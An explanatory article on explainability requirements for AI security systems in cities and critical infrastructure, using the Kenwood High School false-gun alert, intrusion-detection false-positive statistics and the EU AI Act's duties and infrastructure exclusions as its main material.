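# Explainability requirements for AI security decisions in smart cities and critical infrastructure

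## Automated security decisions and what it means to explain one

An explainability requirement is a demand that the operators of an AI system be able to give the reasons for a particular output. Such demands appear in law, official guidance and complaints from people a system has wrongly singled out. They arise in cities and in critical infrastructure, such as power, water and transport, because AI now helps make *security decisions* there. These are decisions to flag, dismiss, escalate or respond to a suspected threat to people, property, networks or physical processes.

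Sensors around a city collect data, and software analyses it on a central server or on small computers near the sensors (Ahmad, Maabreh and colleagues, 2020, *Developing Future Human-Centered Smart Cities*). This basic arrangement varies little, but systems differ in the kind of data they collect, the kind of threat they look for, and how much they do before a person gets involved.

### Four kinds of system

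*Network intrusion detection* software watches the traffic on a computer network for signs of an attack. *Kitsune* (Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector of the same name and tests it on a working network of surveillance cameras. For every packet (a small unit of data) that arrives, the detector computes 115 statistics about the number, size and irregularity of timing of recent packets from the same sender and between the same two machines, over five windows that run from a tenth of a second to a minute. Small neural networks called autoencoders try to reproduce those statistics. Because they were trained only on normal traffic, they reproduce normal traffic well and unfamiliar traffic badly, so a larger error indicates more unusual traffic. The detector stores the largest error from training, φ, and afterwards logs an alert whenever a packet's error exceeds φ × β,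 where β is a sensitivity setting. The paper gives the example of a camera whose video packets have legitimate content but start to arrive at irregular intervals, a possible sign that an intruder is intercepting the feed.

Alerts like this usually go to a *security operations centre* (SOC), a team of analysts who monitor alerts and investigate suspected intrusions. According to Auburn University's *McCrary program provides cyber defense for local governments across the state* (2026), one such centre monitors the networks of Alabama cities around the clock, and some of its clients are small towns with two IT staff. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2024) lists network anomaly detection for a SOC among the AI uses of its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The City of Dallas chose an AI detection product for its SOC, according to a vendor announcement in Security Today, *City of Dallas Selects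 AI Cybersecurity Solution to Fortify Its Critical Infrastructure* (2024).

*Anomaly detection on process data* does a similar job for machinery. The data come from *operational technology* (OT), the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment. One kind of OT is an *industrial control system* (ICS), the sensors, controllers and supervisory software that run an industrial process. In December 2025, CISA and eight partner agencies published joint guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The uses it lists include models that analyse data from a plant's supervisory system, find early signs of equipment trouble and alert the *operators*, the people who run the plant.

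Suppose a pump at a waterworks is drawing its usual current and its valve reports "open", but the flow reading has dropped well below what a model expects from those two values, so the model raises an alert. A worn pump, a failing flow sensor, or an intruder who has closed the valve and falsified its report would all produce this pattern, and the three readings are not enough to determine which is the cause.

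*Perimeter and street surveillance* systems search camera footage for people, faces, vehicles or objects. Omnilert, a Virginia company, sells software that scans footage from existing cameras for visible firearms. Baltimore County, Maryland, introduced it in 2023 and had it running in all its schools by the spring of 2024. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the number of cameras as more than 7,000.

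*Automated traffic control* differs from the other three in that the system often responds before a person has seen the data. Kabir, Hasan and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Smart City Application*, list signal control and dynamic route guidance among the uses of AI in city transport, and CISA and its partners include systems that automate the flow of vehicles among the OT that can hurt people. Suppose road sensors at a junction suddenly report 400 cars a minute on a side street that normally carries 20. Before anyone in the control room sees that count, the controller may accept it and hold the side street's light at green, or treat it as a fault or an attack and fall back on fixed timings.

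### One alert, link by link

All four kinds follow the same steps. A model turns sensor data into a score, the software issues an alert if the score is above a threshold, and a person or a machine responds. The best-documented recent example comes from Omnilert's software in Baltimore County.

*School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) describes a lawsuit that four students filed in November 2026. The students say they were eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School on the evening of 20 October 2025, waiting for a ride after football practice, when eight police officers ran up, several with guns drawn. By their account, the officers made them kneel, handcuffed them and searched them, but found no weapon. There are at least five true explanations for the incident, one for each link in the chain of events that led to it.

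The sensor, a camera, recorded a 16-year-old, Taki Allen, with something in his hand. According to a report by Maryland's Inspector General for Education, quoted in The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, the item "extended slightly beyond the fingers" and Allen held it at a slight angle near the hip or pocket. A camera at a different angle might have recorded nothing to flag.

Accounts differ on why the model raised the alert. The Banner quotes the inspector general as attributing it to the position and angle of the hand, and a company spokesperson as blaming, among other things, the lighting on the bag. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports the inspector general as finding that hand movement, the object's position and its reflective surface all played a part. Each of these explanations is plausible to someone looking at the picture, but choosing between them would require knowing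 what the model computed from it.

According to the lawsuit, the model gave a 90 percent probability that a firearm was present. That score alone doesn't explain the alert. It led to one because someone had already set the alert threshold below 90 percent, probably with no particular student in mind. With a threshold of 95 percent, the same model and image would not have produced an alert.

That choice trades *false positives*, which are alerts with no real threat behind them, against *false negatives*, which are real threats that raise no alert. Matthews reports that Omnilert also faces a lawsuit alleging that its software missed the handgun in a fatal shooting at a Nashville school in January 2025. Lowering the threshold would make the system miss fewer guns but flag more students with crisps for review.

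Because real threats are rare, even a very accurate model can produce far more false alarms than real detections. If a district's cameras supply a million images of people in a week and only one shows a gun, a model that correctly classifies 99.99 percent of the harmless images will still produce about 100 false alarms. False alarms are also hard to count. The students' lawsuit alleges that more than 99 percent of the county's alerts were false positives. But as Matthews points out, the inspector general found that fewer than 1 percent of the alerts forwarded to the district required a call to the police, and some of the others involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Whether a toy gun counts as a false positive depends on whether the system is meant to find guns, things shaped like guns, or reasons to call the police.

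According to Matthews, Omnilert's monitoring staff review alerts before passing them on. They had filtered out 96 percent of what the software flagged in the county, but they let this alert through, and it went out at 7:04 p.m. to fifteen people, ten of them in the police department. By 7:06 two school safety officials and a police representative had looked at the images and cancelled the alert. At 7:17 the school's principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23 in response to "a suspicious person with a weapon".

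The police came because people kept passing on a cancelled alert as if it were live. The model had mistaken a bag for a gun, but reviewers caught that mistake seventeen minutes before the first officer arrived. The inspector general found that the display could contribute to the confusion, because a user who opened the image on a phone and zoomed in on the hand could overlook the cancellation message. The enlarged image was the closest thing the principal had to an explanation, and studying it made the cancellation easier to miss. Even an accurate account of the model's reasoning would only have addressed an error that reviewers had already corrected.

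### Why some models are hard to read

Most demands for explanation nevertheless concern the model, because people cannot ask a colleague or look up a setting to understand it, as they can with other parts of the decision. How hard a model is to interpret depends on how it works.

Suppose a network team writes a rule that raises an alert when one address sends more than 1,000 connection requests in ten seconds and completes fewer than ten of them. When the alert goes off, anyone can look up the two counts, compare them with the two limits and see what change would have prevented it. A short list of such rules, or a short decision tree, is an *interpretable model*, one simple enough that a person can follow its computation directly. A list of 10,000 interacting rules would not qualify because nobody can hold them all in mind.

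A neural network is opaque even though an engineer can print out every number in it. Each unit multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds up the results and applies a nonlinear function to the sum, and the next layer does the same to the output. But no line of the printout corresponds to a statement such as "the packets are arriving irregularly", because training spreads any such pattern over many weights, and each weight contributes to many patterns. Kitsune's autoencoders are tiny, with three layers and at most seven inputs each, but even there the final score is one network's error in reproducing the errors of all the others. A deep image detector may have dozens of layers and many millions of weights, and its inputs are single pixels, which mean nothing on their own.

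Practical design choices can also make a decision harder to explain. To save memory, Kitsune discards each packet and its statistics as soon as it has scored them, and it logs only the packet's details when it raises an alert. Unless someone recorded the traffic separately, an analyst cannot later recompute the 115 statistics to see which ones looked wrong.

When a model is opaque, the usual remedy is a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate method generates after the model produces its output. The most common type is *feature attribution*, which scores how much each input contributed to that output. It might assign most of the score to the flow reading for the waterworks pump, or shade the region around a hand in a camera image.

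### Explaining one output and describing a system

An *explanation* is an account, given to a particular person, of why a system produced a particular output. *Transparency* is openness about the system as a whole, including how its makers built it and how it operates. CISA and its partners make the same distinction. They write that explainability "clarifies why an AI made a specific decision", while transparency concerns how the system works overall.

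The terms are still used inconsistently. One paragraph later, the agencies use "transparency" to mean insight into the rationale for decisions, which they had defined as explainability. Ahmad and colleagues use "interpretability" to mean people's ability to understand the cause of a model's decision, while Kabir and colleagues list interpretability, transparency, understandability and explainability as joint goals. A buyer who asks a vendor for "transparency" may therefore get a document about training data when the control room operators wanted reasons for alerts.

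Kenwood shows how much transparency about a system can differ from an explanation of a single decision. The school district said publicly how many cameras the system uses, that it flags objects and not individuals, and who reviews the alerts. That information would be the same whichever student the software had flagged. The inspector general's finding that the software takes no account of race or gender also describes the whole system. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, told The Banner that he still believed racial bias had played a part, and he asked whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if the boys had been white. No description of the software can answer that question, because it concerns a decision a person made after the software's alert.

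Statistical summaries of a model also don't necessarily explain a single decision. Packet counts may drive most of a detector's alerts over a year, while tonight's alert may depend entirely on timing. An interpretable model avoids this problem because the rules that describe the model also produce each output.

### Who asks, and what they want to know

Different people want different things from an explanation of the same alert. Suppose, for example, that operators respond to an alert about the waterworks pump by shutting it down, and a few streets lose their water.

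| Recipient | Question about the pump alert |
|---|---|
| Operator, who runs the plant | Do I need to stop the pump now, and what should I check first? |
| SOC analyst, who investigates intrusions | Is this an attacker or a worn part, and if an attacker, how did they get in? |
| Engineer, who maintains the equipment and the model | Has the sensor failed, or is the model out of date since we last serviced the pump? |
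| Auditor, who reviews the decision afterwards | Who decided what, on what evidence, and did they follow the procedure? |
| Affected person, here a household without water | Why did you cut off my supply, and how can I object? |

A feature attribution that assigns most of the score to the flow reading gives the engineer a good starting point. The operator learns from it which gauge to check, but not whether to stop the pump, and it is useless to the household. The auditor needs records. At Kenwood, the inspector general could not verify that staff had received in-person training before the system went live because nobody produced attendance logs, and no method for explaining a model's output could have replaced them.

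The people affected by an automated security decision tend to be the last to get an explanation. The students said that at the scene they heard one officer say "It's the Omnilert", which identified the source of the alert but not the reason for it. The police did show Allen the image, which gave him something specific to dispute, and he disagreed that the bag looked like a gun. But he saw the image only after officers had stopped him.

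Four separate tests determine whether an explanation is good. *Faithfulness* is how closely the explanation matches what the model computed. *Actionability* is how well it tells its recipient what to check or do next. *Appropriate reliance* is whether people who receive it get better at accepting the system's output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. The fourth test is how much accuracy, speed or money the operator gives up to have the explanation.

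## Why explanations are demanded

Surveys of AI in smart cities and cybersecurity mostly justify explanations by appealing to trust. Ahmad and colleagues write that explainability builds users' trust, speeds up adoption by industry and helps people detect bias, but give no user data to support this. *A Survey of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Smart Cities* (Javed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) says in a list of benefits for healthcare that explainability can "improve trust levels", but the list includes no measurements of trust.

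Kabir and colleagues come closer to offering evidence by citing an IBM survey in which more than 60 percent of executives felt uncomfortable with black-box AI. But IBM sells explanation tools, and even if the survey's results are accurate, they show only that executives want explanations, not that explanations improve decisions. Kabir and colleagues also write that explainability and accuracy trade off against each other, but two sentences later they write that explainable AI (XAI) offers the highest level of both.

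Srivastava, Jhaveri and colleagues (2022) claim in *XAI for Cybersecurity* that biases in datasets "could be completely eliminated" with explainable AI. They cite no study for this, and it is hard to see how it could be true. An explanation might reveal that a camera system reacts to dark clothing, but someone would still have to collect better images and retrain the model. Their survey also describes research in which attackers could use explanations to get past antivirus software.

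The better arguments for explanations depend on what a particular person could do with one, rather than on whether it builds trust. Trust is a poor goal because an analyst who trusts alerts more will make worse decisions if 99 of every 100 are false.

### Catching errors

1. Detection systems make errors, and acting on an error can do serious harm.
2. A person who knows why a system raised an alert can spot errors that they would miss if they saw only the alert.
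3. Therefore, systems should give the people who handle alerts the reasons for them.

Errors can be common even when a detector is accurate. Suppose a city's network produces 1,000,000 events a day, such as logins and connections, and 10 of them are malicious. A detector that catches 99 percent of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day and about 10 correct ones.

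- True alerts: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- False alerts: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Share of alerts that are real: 9.9 ÷ 1,009.9 ≈ 1 percent

Catching all 10 malicious events would barely change the share of alerts that are real. Raising that share to half would require cutting the false-positive rate about a hundredfold, to 0.001 percent. Judging an alert by the detector's accuracy while forgetting how rare attacks are is the *base-rate fallacy*. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) credits Stefan Axelsson with formalising it for intrusion detection. At five minutes per alert, this detector would keep more than ten analysts busy for a full eight-hour shift every day, almost entirely with false alarms.

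A confidence score on each alert would help analysts decide where to start, but it can't correct for anything missing from the model's data. An explanation can help an analyst connect the alert to facts the model never had. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 false alerts come from the city's own vulnerability scanner, a program that probes machines for weaknesses much as an intruder would. The model may give all 600 a high score because the traffic looks like an attack. If each alert includes the explanation "this address contacted 250 machines in a minute", an analyst who recognises the scanner's address can dismiss all 600, which raises the share of real alerts among the rest to about 2.4 percent.

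Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs for *99% False Positives*, whose title uses one lead analyst's estimate. Fourteen of the 20 survey respondents agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and two disagreed. The interviews, however, revealed that most of these alarms were *benign triggers*, in which the alarm correctly matches its rule but the activity has a legitimate purpose. One company sells a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale sets off an alarm because "drop table" is also a command that deletes part of a database. An analyst who can see which words set off the alarm can dismiss it at once.

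In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from four years at the SOC of a supercomputing centre in Illinois, which received between 24,000 and 134,000 a day. Only 0.01 percent were connected to a successful attack, a hundredth of the share in the example above. About 49 percent were benign triggers, and at least 27 percent came from attacks that failed. To recognise a benign trigger, an analyst has to know what the organisation normally does as well as why the alarm went off. The centre also suffered 11 successful attacks in that period, and explanations of alerts would not have helped with four of them, because network alerts could not have detected them.

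Security analysts complain about unexplained alarms. One told Alahmadi and colleagues about being unable to have "really high respect" for a tool that gave no usable reason for its alarms. But only two of the 20 survey respondents used machine-learning tools, and this analyst was complaining about commercial products whose vendors kept the detection logic secret. Those vendors could fix the problem by publishing their detection rules, without any new method for explaining neural networks.

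Analysts may not need reasons to sort alerts correctly. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts six real cases from their own SOC, their usual tools and 30 minutes. The analysts classified 60 of 72 cases correctly but correctly explained only 22 of those 60. In a case about software developers' traffic, 11 of the 12 correctly called the alarm false, but only one could say why.

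These analysts may have relied on experience they couldn't put into words, but some may have guessed well. Four of the six cases were false alarms, so someone who dismissed all six would have scored 67 percent. Many participants complained of missing information, although nearly all of it was in the logs or the SOC's equipment database. An explanation that put the relevant facts next to the alert might have helped them. The study did not test this, but a controlled user study could.

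### Answering for a decision

1. Someone has to answer for a security decision, whether to a customer, a regulator, a court or the public.
2. To answer for a decision, a person must be able to give reasons for it.
3. A person who acted on a system's output can give reasons only if they understand why the system produced that output.
4. Therefore, people who answer for decisions need explanations of the outputs they act on.

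The law often determines who must answer for a decision. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) traces the demand for reasons to the ordinary human practice of justifying what we do, which becomes stricter as the stakes rise. On this view, the people who use an AI system should be able to explain the decisions they base on it, but the system itself isn't expected to justify them.

Moosmann and colleagues found that people often can't give reasons for their own good decisions. This raises the question of why a city that accepts an analyst's correct but unexplained judgement should reject a machine's. One possible answer is that the city should expect explanations from analysts too. SOC customers expect an account of what went wrong after a mistake, and an analyst who writes only that the activity looked normal hasn't given one.

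A bigger difficulty is that the reasons for acting on an output differ from the reasons the model produced it. An operator at the waterworks who stops a pump after an alert might justify it by saying that the model was right in eight of its last ten alerts, that stopping the pump for an hour does little harm, and that a burst main would have flooded a street. This is a good answer, but it doesn't explain how the model works. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes justifying the use of a model, which depends partly on its overall track record, from challenging one of its decisions.

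However, a detector's track record can justify some actions but not others. If 1 percent of its alerts are real, an analyst has good reason to spend five minutes on an alert, but not to disconnect a hospital from the network. Before taking drastic action, the person responsible needs evidence about the specific case. An explanation of the output might provide some, but so might a second sensor or a phone call to the plant. At Kenwood, reviewers cancelled the alert after looking at the images, without needing to know how the model had processed the pixels.

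*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* makes the more modest claim that even an approximate explanation can help clinicians justify decisions they make with AI. That seems right if the approximation is close. If it isn't, the clinician will give a reason that had little to do with the output.

### Contesting a decision

1. A person harmed by a wrong security decision should be able to challenge it.
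2. To challenge it effectively, they must be able to point to something wrong with it.
3. They can't do that without knowing the grounds for the decision.
4. Therefore, affected persons need explanations.

If this argument is right, explanations serve a purpose that a track record can't. Someone the police stop after a false face match gains nothing from learning that the system is right about most people. But which explanation they get matters a great deal.

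Huang and Grote define contestability as having enough information to demand that an institution revoke its decision. They examine *counterfactual explanations*, which describe how an output would have changed if some inputs had been different. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved a loan if their income had been $5,000 higher. Such explanations are easy to understand and produce, and they can help someone who wants a different decision next time. Huang and Grote are pessimistic about their value for challenging a decision already made, because a counterfactual is an inefficient way to find a fault in the data or the computation. If the bank recorded the applicant's income incorrectly, it would be more useful to show them the income on file.

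The same problem arises with a face match. A woman might learn that the system would not have matched her if her eyes had been slightly further apart, but that gives her nothing to dispute. The police could help her contest the match without explaining the model's computation. If they showed her the two photographs, she could point out the differences. If they told her when and where the camera recorded the suspect, she could show that she was at work.

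Huang and Grote suggest letting people test their own counterfactuals on the model a limited number of times. That could work for loans, but if a city offered it for intrusion detection, attackers could also use it to practice evading detection. Security agencies give this risk as one reason for secrecy.

Many security decisions also can't be undone, whereas a bank can later approve a loan it wrongly refused. After a mistaken search at gunpoint, the person searched can only complain, ask for a correction to a police record or seek compensation, perhaps months later. An explanation is useful then only if someone kept the evidence.

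### Finding the fault and restoring service

1. After a failure or an attack, engineers must find the cause before they can safely restore service.
2. The system's output alone does not identify the cause.
3. An explanation of the output narrows the search.
4. Therefore, engineers and auditors need explanations.

At a waterworks, an abnormal flow reading can come from a worn pump, a failing flow sensor, or an intruder who has closed a valve. Engineers can replace the pump or recalibrate the sensor and resume operation, but if an intruder has closed the valve, restarting the pump could damage it and leave the intruder in control. A feature attribution that singles out the flow reading fits all three causes equally well.

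Errors in the detector can be just as hard to trace. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) gives three reasons an industrial detector might miss an attack: its model of normal operation may be out of date, the attack may differ too little from normal operation, or the scoring and alarm threshold may make poor use of a difference that is there. No alarm goes off in any of these cases, so they look the same from the outside.

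The proposed remedy is for engineers to run controlled comparisons after the event, changing one part of the detector at a time and rerunning it. In a case study of one detector, the effect of a change to the model depended on how the engineers had set the reference for normal operation. Average precision, which measures how well the scores rank attacks above normal data, fell from 0.573 to 0.452 under one reference and rose to 0.593 under another. An explanation of a single output would not have revealed this. The engineers needed saved data and a detector they could rerun, but some detectors, such as Kitsune, discard that data.

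Auditors also need records. SOC teams often silence recurring false alarms by adding exceptions to their detection rules, and *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that these exceptions accumulate and persist. Each exception is a standing decision to dismiss a certain kind of alert. An auditor who finds a five-year-old exception needs to know why someone added it, and can't learn that by analysing the rule.

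### Is tested reliability enough?

The debate about medical AI has raised a serious objection to demanding explanations, which is that a system should be judged by whether it works, and careful testing is a better guide to that than an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain. Surgeons, by contrast, had a plausible explanation for why removing as much breast tissue as possible should stop cancer from returning, and they performed drastic operations for decades before trials showed that the theory was wrong and the operations were unnecessary. If an opaque model makes better diagnoses than an interpretable one, insisting on the interpretable one will harm patients.

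People who favour explanations often cite a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk because they tended to survive, but they survived because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Researchers took this as a reason to prefer models they could read and correct. A defender of testing can reply that the prediction was accurate, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs intensive care. On that view, the right safeguard is to test a system for each use and allow it only for the uses it has passed.

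*Beyond transparency* (2025) defends the general version of this position, *computational reliabilism*, according to which a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable. Evidence of reliability comes from outside the algorithm, for example from performance measures and the competence of the experts who built it, so nobody has to see how the algorithm works inside.

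The objection refutes the idea that an unexplained system is automatically untrustworthy, but it is weaker when threats are rare. The detector in the worked example could pass every test its makers set, and an analyst who believed each of its alerts would still be wrong 99 times out of 100. Reliability tests would measure that error rate, but they wouldn't help the analyst find the ten real alerts among the false ones.

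Reliability also doesn't settle what to do when an experienced operator disagrees with the model. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) points out that a track record resolves such a disagreement only if one side is demonstrably more reliable than the other, which is rarely, if ever, the case and is difficult to establish.

The usual reply to the objection is that conditions change after a security system is tested. Pumps wear out, cities replace sensors, and attackers look for cases the tests left out. Unlike a disease in a clinical trial, an intruder may well study the detector and change behaviour in response.

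Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, offers good evidence that test results can fail to carry over from a simulator to a real plant. He compared 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on a real facility that circulates sodium, adding the same kinds of artificial disturbance to recordings of normal operation at each. Each detector was allowed a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, as in the worked example. When the disturbances stayed within the equipment's permitted range, and so would not set off a simple limit alarm, the older statistical methods reached a detection rate of 100 percent on six of seven disturbances in the simulator. Neural methods reached at least 89 percent on two. On data from the real plant, detection rates fell unevenly, and the neural methods did worst. Detectors that ranked higher on one process tended to rank higher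 on the other, so the simulator gave some guidance about which detector to buy, but not about how many attacks it would catch. Blakely did not tune the disturbances to evade any particular detector, and an attacker who did would be a harder test.

These results show that a good score on a simulator is not enough, but they don't show that explanations would solve the problem. A more direct remedy is to test the detector at the plant where it will run, monitor its performance and retest it after the equipment changes. An explanation can help, for instance by showing that the detector's output depends mostly on a sensor that engineers replaced last week. But a model operating outside its tested range may produce a convincing explanation of a wrong output, and Ahmad and colleagues note that attackers can use explanations to design more effective attacks.

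Limiting what an untested system can do may make more sense. Blackman, reviewing the medical debate, finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling but does not extend it to every medical AI that lacks an explanation. A waterworks could likewise use an opaque detector to rank alerts for an operator, but not let it close valves on its own until it has a track record at that plant.

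## What laws and official guidance require

The European Union has a binding law on the subject, the AI Act, which came into force in August 2024 and was amended in July 2026. In the United States, CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offer operators voluntary guidance.

The Act divides its duties between *providers*, who develop an AI system and put it on the market, and *deployers*, who use it in their work. For grid software, the provider would usually be a vendor and the deployer a utility. The duties that concern explanation apply only to *high-risk* systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can be high-risk. It can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment, or it can have a use listed in Annex III of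 the Act, such as face recognition at a distance (point 1) or critical infrastructure (point 2).

### Four duties

*Article 13*, in the European Commission's text with the 2026 amendments, requires providers to make a high-risk system "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". They must also supply instructions that state the system's tested accuracy, what could lower it, and how to collect and read the logs. The instructions must include two items that come closer to explanation, but only "where applicable": information that helps deployers interpret the output, and a description of any technical means the system has to help explain it.

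Article 13 mainly requires transparency about the system, and explaining each output is only one way to provide it. A vendor whose detector has no explanation feature could therefore argue that it has no such feature to describe. Suppose the manual for a waterworks detector states that 70 percent of alerts scoring above 0.9 in testing matched a real fault, and that accuracy drops after a pump replacement. An operator could use that information to interpret a score of 0.93 without knowing why tonight's readings produced it. A regulator might still insist on more, because the general standard is open-ended.

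Article 14 requires providers to enable the people overseeing a running system to "correctly interpret" its output, override it, and stop the system in a safe state. Providers must also enable them to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the interpretation requirement takes account of the "tools and methods available". If no good tool exists for a model, the article does not oblige the provider to invent one or switch to an interpretable model.

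The article also does not require a person to approve each output before it takes effect. An AI traffic controller can change the lights on its own as long as someone can monitor and interrupt it. But if a utility switches off a malfunctioning anomaly detector, the grid keeps running with nobody watching for anomalies, so a safe state has to include something that takes the detector's place.

The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, border and asylum authorities. When police act on a false match, it can lead to an arrest. The article does not address whether overseers catch errors in practice.

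Deployers have their own duties under Article 26, as it stood in May 2026. They must follow the system's instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, and suspend use of the system if they have reason to think it poses a risk. They must keep the automatically generated logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, which must be at least six months. If they use an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people, they must tell those people that they are doing so, although a separate directive governs what the police disclose.

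Such a notice gives people no more information than the Kenwood students got from the officer who named Omnilert. The minimum period for keeping logs may also be too short for people who want to challenge a decision. The Kenwood students sued more than a year after the police searched them. A deployer that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted them by then.

Only *Article 86* gives a person affected by a decision the right to an explanation. That person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies when the deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.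 It doesn't apply where other EU or national law restricts it, or where other EU law already provides it.

The article does not require a feature attribution or any other account of what the model computed. An explanation can still be useful without one. If such a right had applied at Kenwood, an account of how a cancelled alert still reached the police would have been far more useful to Taki Allen in making a complaint than a shaded image of his hand. The article does not define "meaningful", so there is a risk that a deployer will treat a form letter as meeting that standard.

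### The exclusion of critical infrastructure

Article 86 applies to every high-risk use in Annex III except those in point 2, which covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A household whose water supply stops because of an AI system's alert therefore has no right to an explanation under the Act.

The European Commission's text of *Article 27* contains the same exclusion. The article requires public bodies and private providers of public services to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must set out who is likely to be affected, what harm those people might suffer, how humans will oversee the system and how people can complain. A copy of *Article 27* headed with the 2026 amending regulation still has the exclusion.

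Under Article 49 as adopted in 2024, providers register infrastructure systems with national authorities rather than in the EU's public database. The preamble of the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), describes a separate change to registration, which shortens the entry for systems whose providers have concluded that they are not high-risk despite having a use listed in Annex III.

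| Duty | Does it apply to a high-risk infrastructure system? |
|---|---|
| Information for deployers (Article 13) | Yes |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Yes |
| Deployer duties, including logs and notice to people (Article 26) | Yes |
| Fundamental-rights impact assessment (Article 27) | No |
| Registration in the public EU database (Article 49) | No, registration is national |
| Explanation to the affected person (Article 86) | No |

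Under the Act, infrastructure operators keep their protections, but the public loses almost all of its own. If guards detain someone at a substation after a camera alert, the utility must tell that person it used AI, though the Act doesn't require it to explain the AI's role.

Neither Article 27 nor Article 86 gives a reason for the exclusion, but one reasonable argument for it is that most infrastructure systems make decisions about equipment. If a model trips a breaker and 4,000 homes lose power, the reasons are the same for every home and do not depend on anyone's personal circumstances, so one public incident report would be more useful than 4,000 individual letters. Recital 96 in the Act's preamble, which explains the impact assessment, is consistent with this argument. Its examples of public services are education, healthcare, social services, housing and justice, where officials routinely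 make decisions about individuals.

Secrecy is the other obvious reason. A trespasser who learns that a camera flagged him for standing by the fence for more than ninety seconds will know to leave sooner next time. The concern is strongest for public registration, since a searchable list of the products that protect each utility would help an attacker choose a target. The impact assessment raises it least, because deployers send the results to a supervisory authority and not to the public.

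Secrecy is a weak reason to exclude a whole sector from Article 86 of the EU AI Act. The article already allows other laws to restrict the right to an explanation, so a government could protect sensitive details without removing the right. It also requires an explanation only of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A utility could tell a man at its fence that a camera had flagged him for loitering and a guard had then called the police, without revealing the ninety-second threshold for an alert.

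Some AI systems in the infrastructure category make decisions about people as well as equipment. The European Commission's draft guidelines include surveillance of electricity sites in this category, and that surveillance involves monitoring people. Data-protection law gives some of those people a separate right to an explanation, which the EU's Court of Justice interpreted in its 2025 Dun & Bradstreet ruling. That right does not cover every decision that involves AI.

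The exclusion of critical infrastructure from Article 86 therefore makes good sense for pumps and breakers but much less for cameras. Legislators could have limited it to decisions about equipment. The current wording also leaves it unclear whether Article 86 applies to face recognition at the gate of a power station. Such a system might fall under both the biometric point of Annex III, which Article 86 covers, and the infrastructure point, which it excludes.

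### How the draft guidelines would treat one utility

According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing on the Commission's draft by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, AI systems that watch the fences around an electricity utility's substations or look for anomalies in its grid data are high-risk, but those that monitor its computer networks for intruders are not.

An infrastructure system is high-risk under the draft only if it is intended for use as a *safety component*, that use concerns the management and operation of one of the sectors in point 2, and the organisation using it is a designated *critical entity*.

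The European Parliament and Council narrowed the definition of a safety component in July 2026 so that the provider's stated purpose determines whether a system qualifies. The provider must intend the system to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or to property. Systems meant solely for convenience, efficiency, automation or better performance do not qualify. The Commission's draft, published seven weeks before the amending law, requires a system to directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. McCann FitzGerald lists six functions that would count, including detecting situations that may directly lead to physical harm, limiting the harm, and supervising another system that performs a safety function.

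The fence cameras count as safety components because they help keep intruders away from equipment. The grid monitor counts if it tracks critical functions such as load distribution, stability or shutdown procedures. A tool that forecasts electricity demand would not count if other systems handled safety. The network monitor does not count because the Commission distinguishes safety components from cybersecurity components and excludes systems used solely for cybersecurity from the infrastructure category.

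That last distinction is hard to apply to an actual attack. Suppose an intruder logs in with an engineer's stolen password and starts opening breakers forty minutes later. The network monitor might flag the login, and the grid monitor might flag the change in load. The Act would require the grid monitor's vendor to help the control room interpret its alert. The analyst who sees the login alert has a better chance of preventing damage, but would have only the information the network monitor's vendor chose to provide. Analysts already complain about commercial tools whose detection logic is secret, and the draft would not address that problem.

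There is a practical argument for excluding systems used solely for cybersecurity from the draft's high-risk category. Utilities buy much the same network security software as banks and universities, and it would be odd for that software to become high-risk because a power company installed it. But some products read both network traffic and process data. Such a product could still be high-risk because the exclusion covers only systems used *solely* for cybersecurity, and this gives its vendor a reason to sell the two functions separately.

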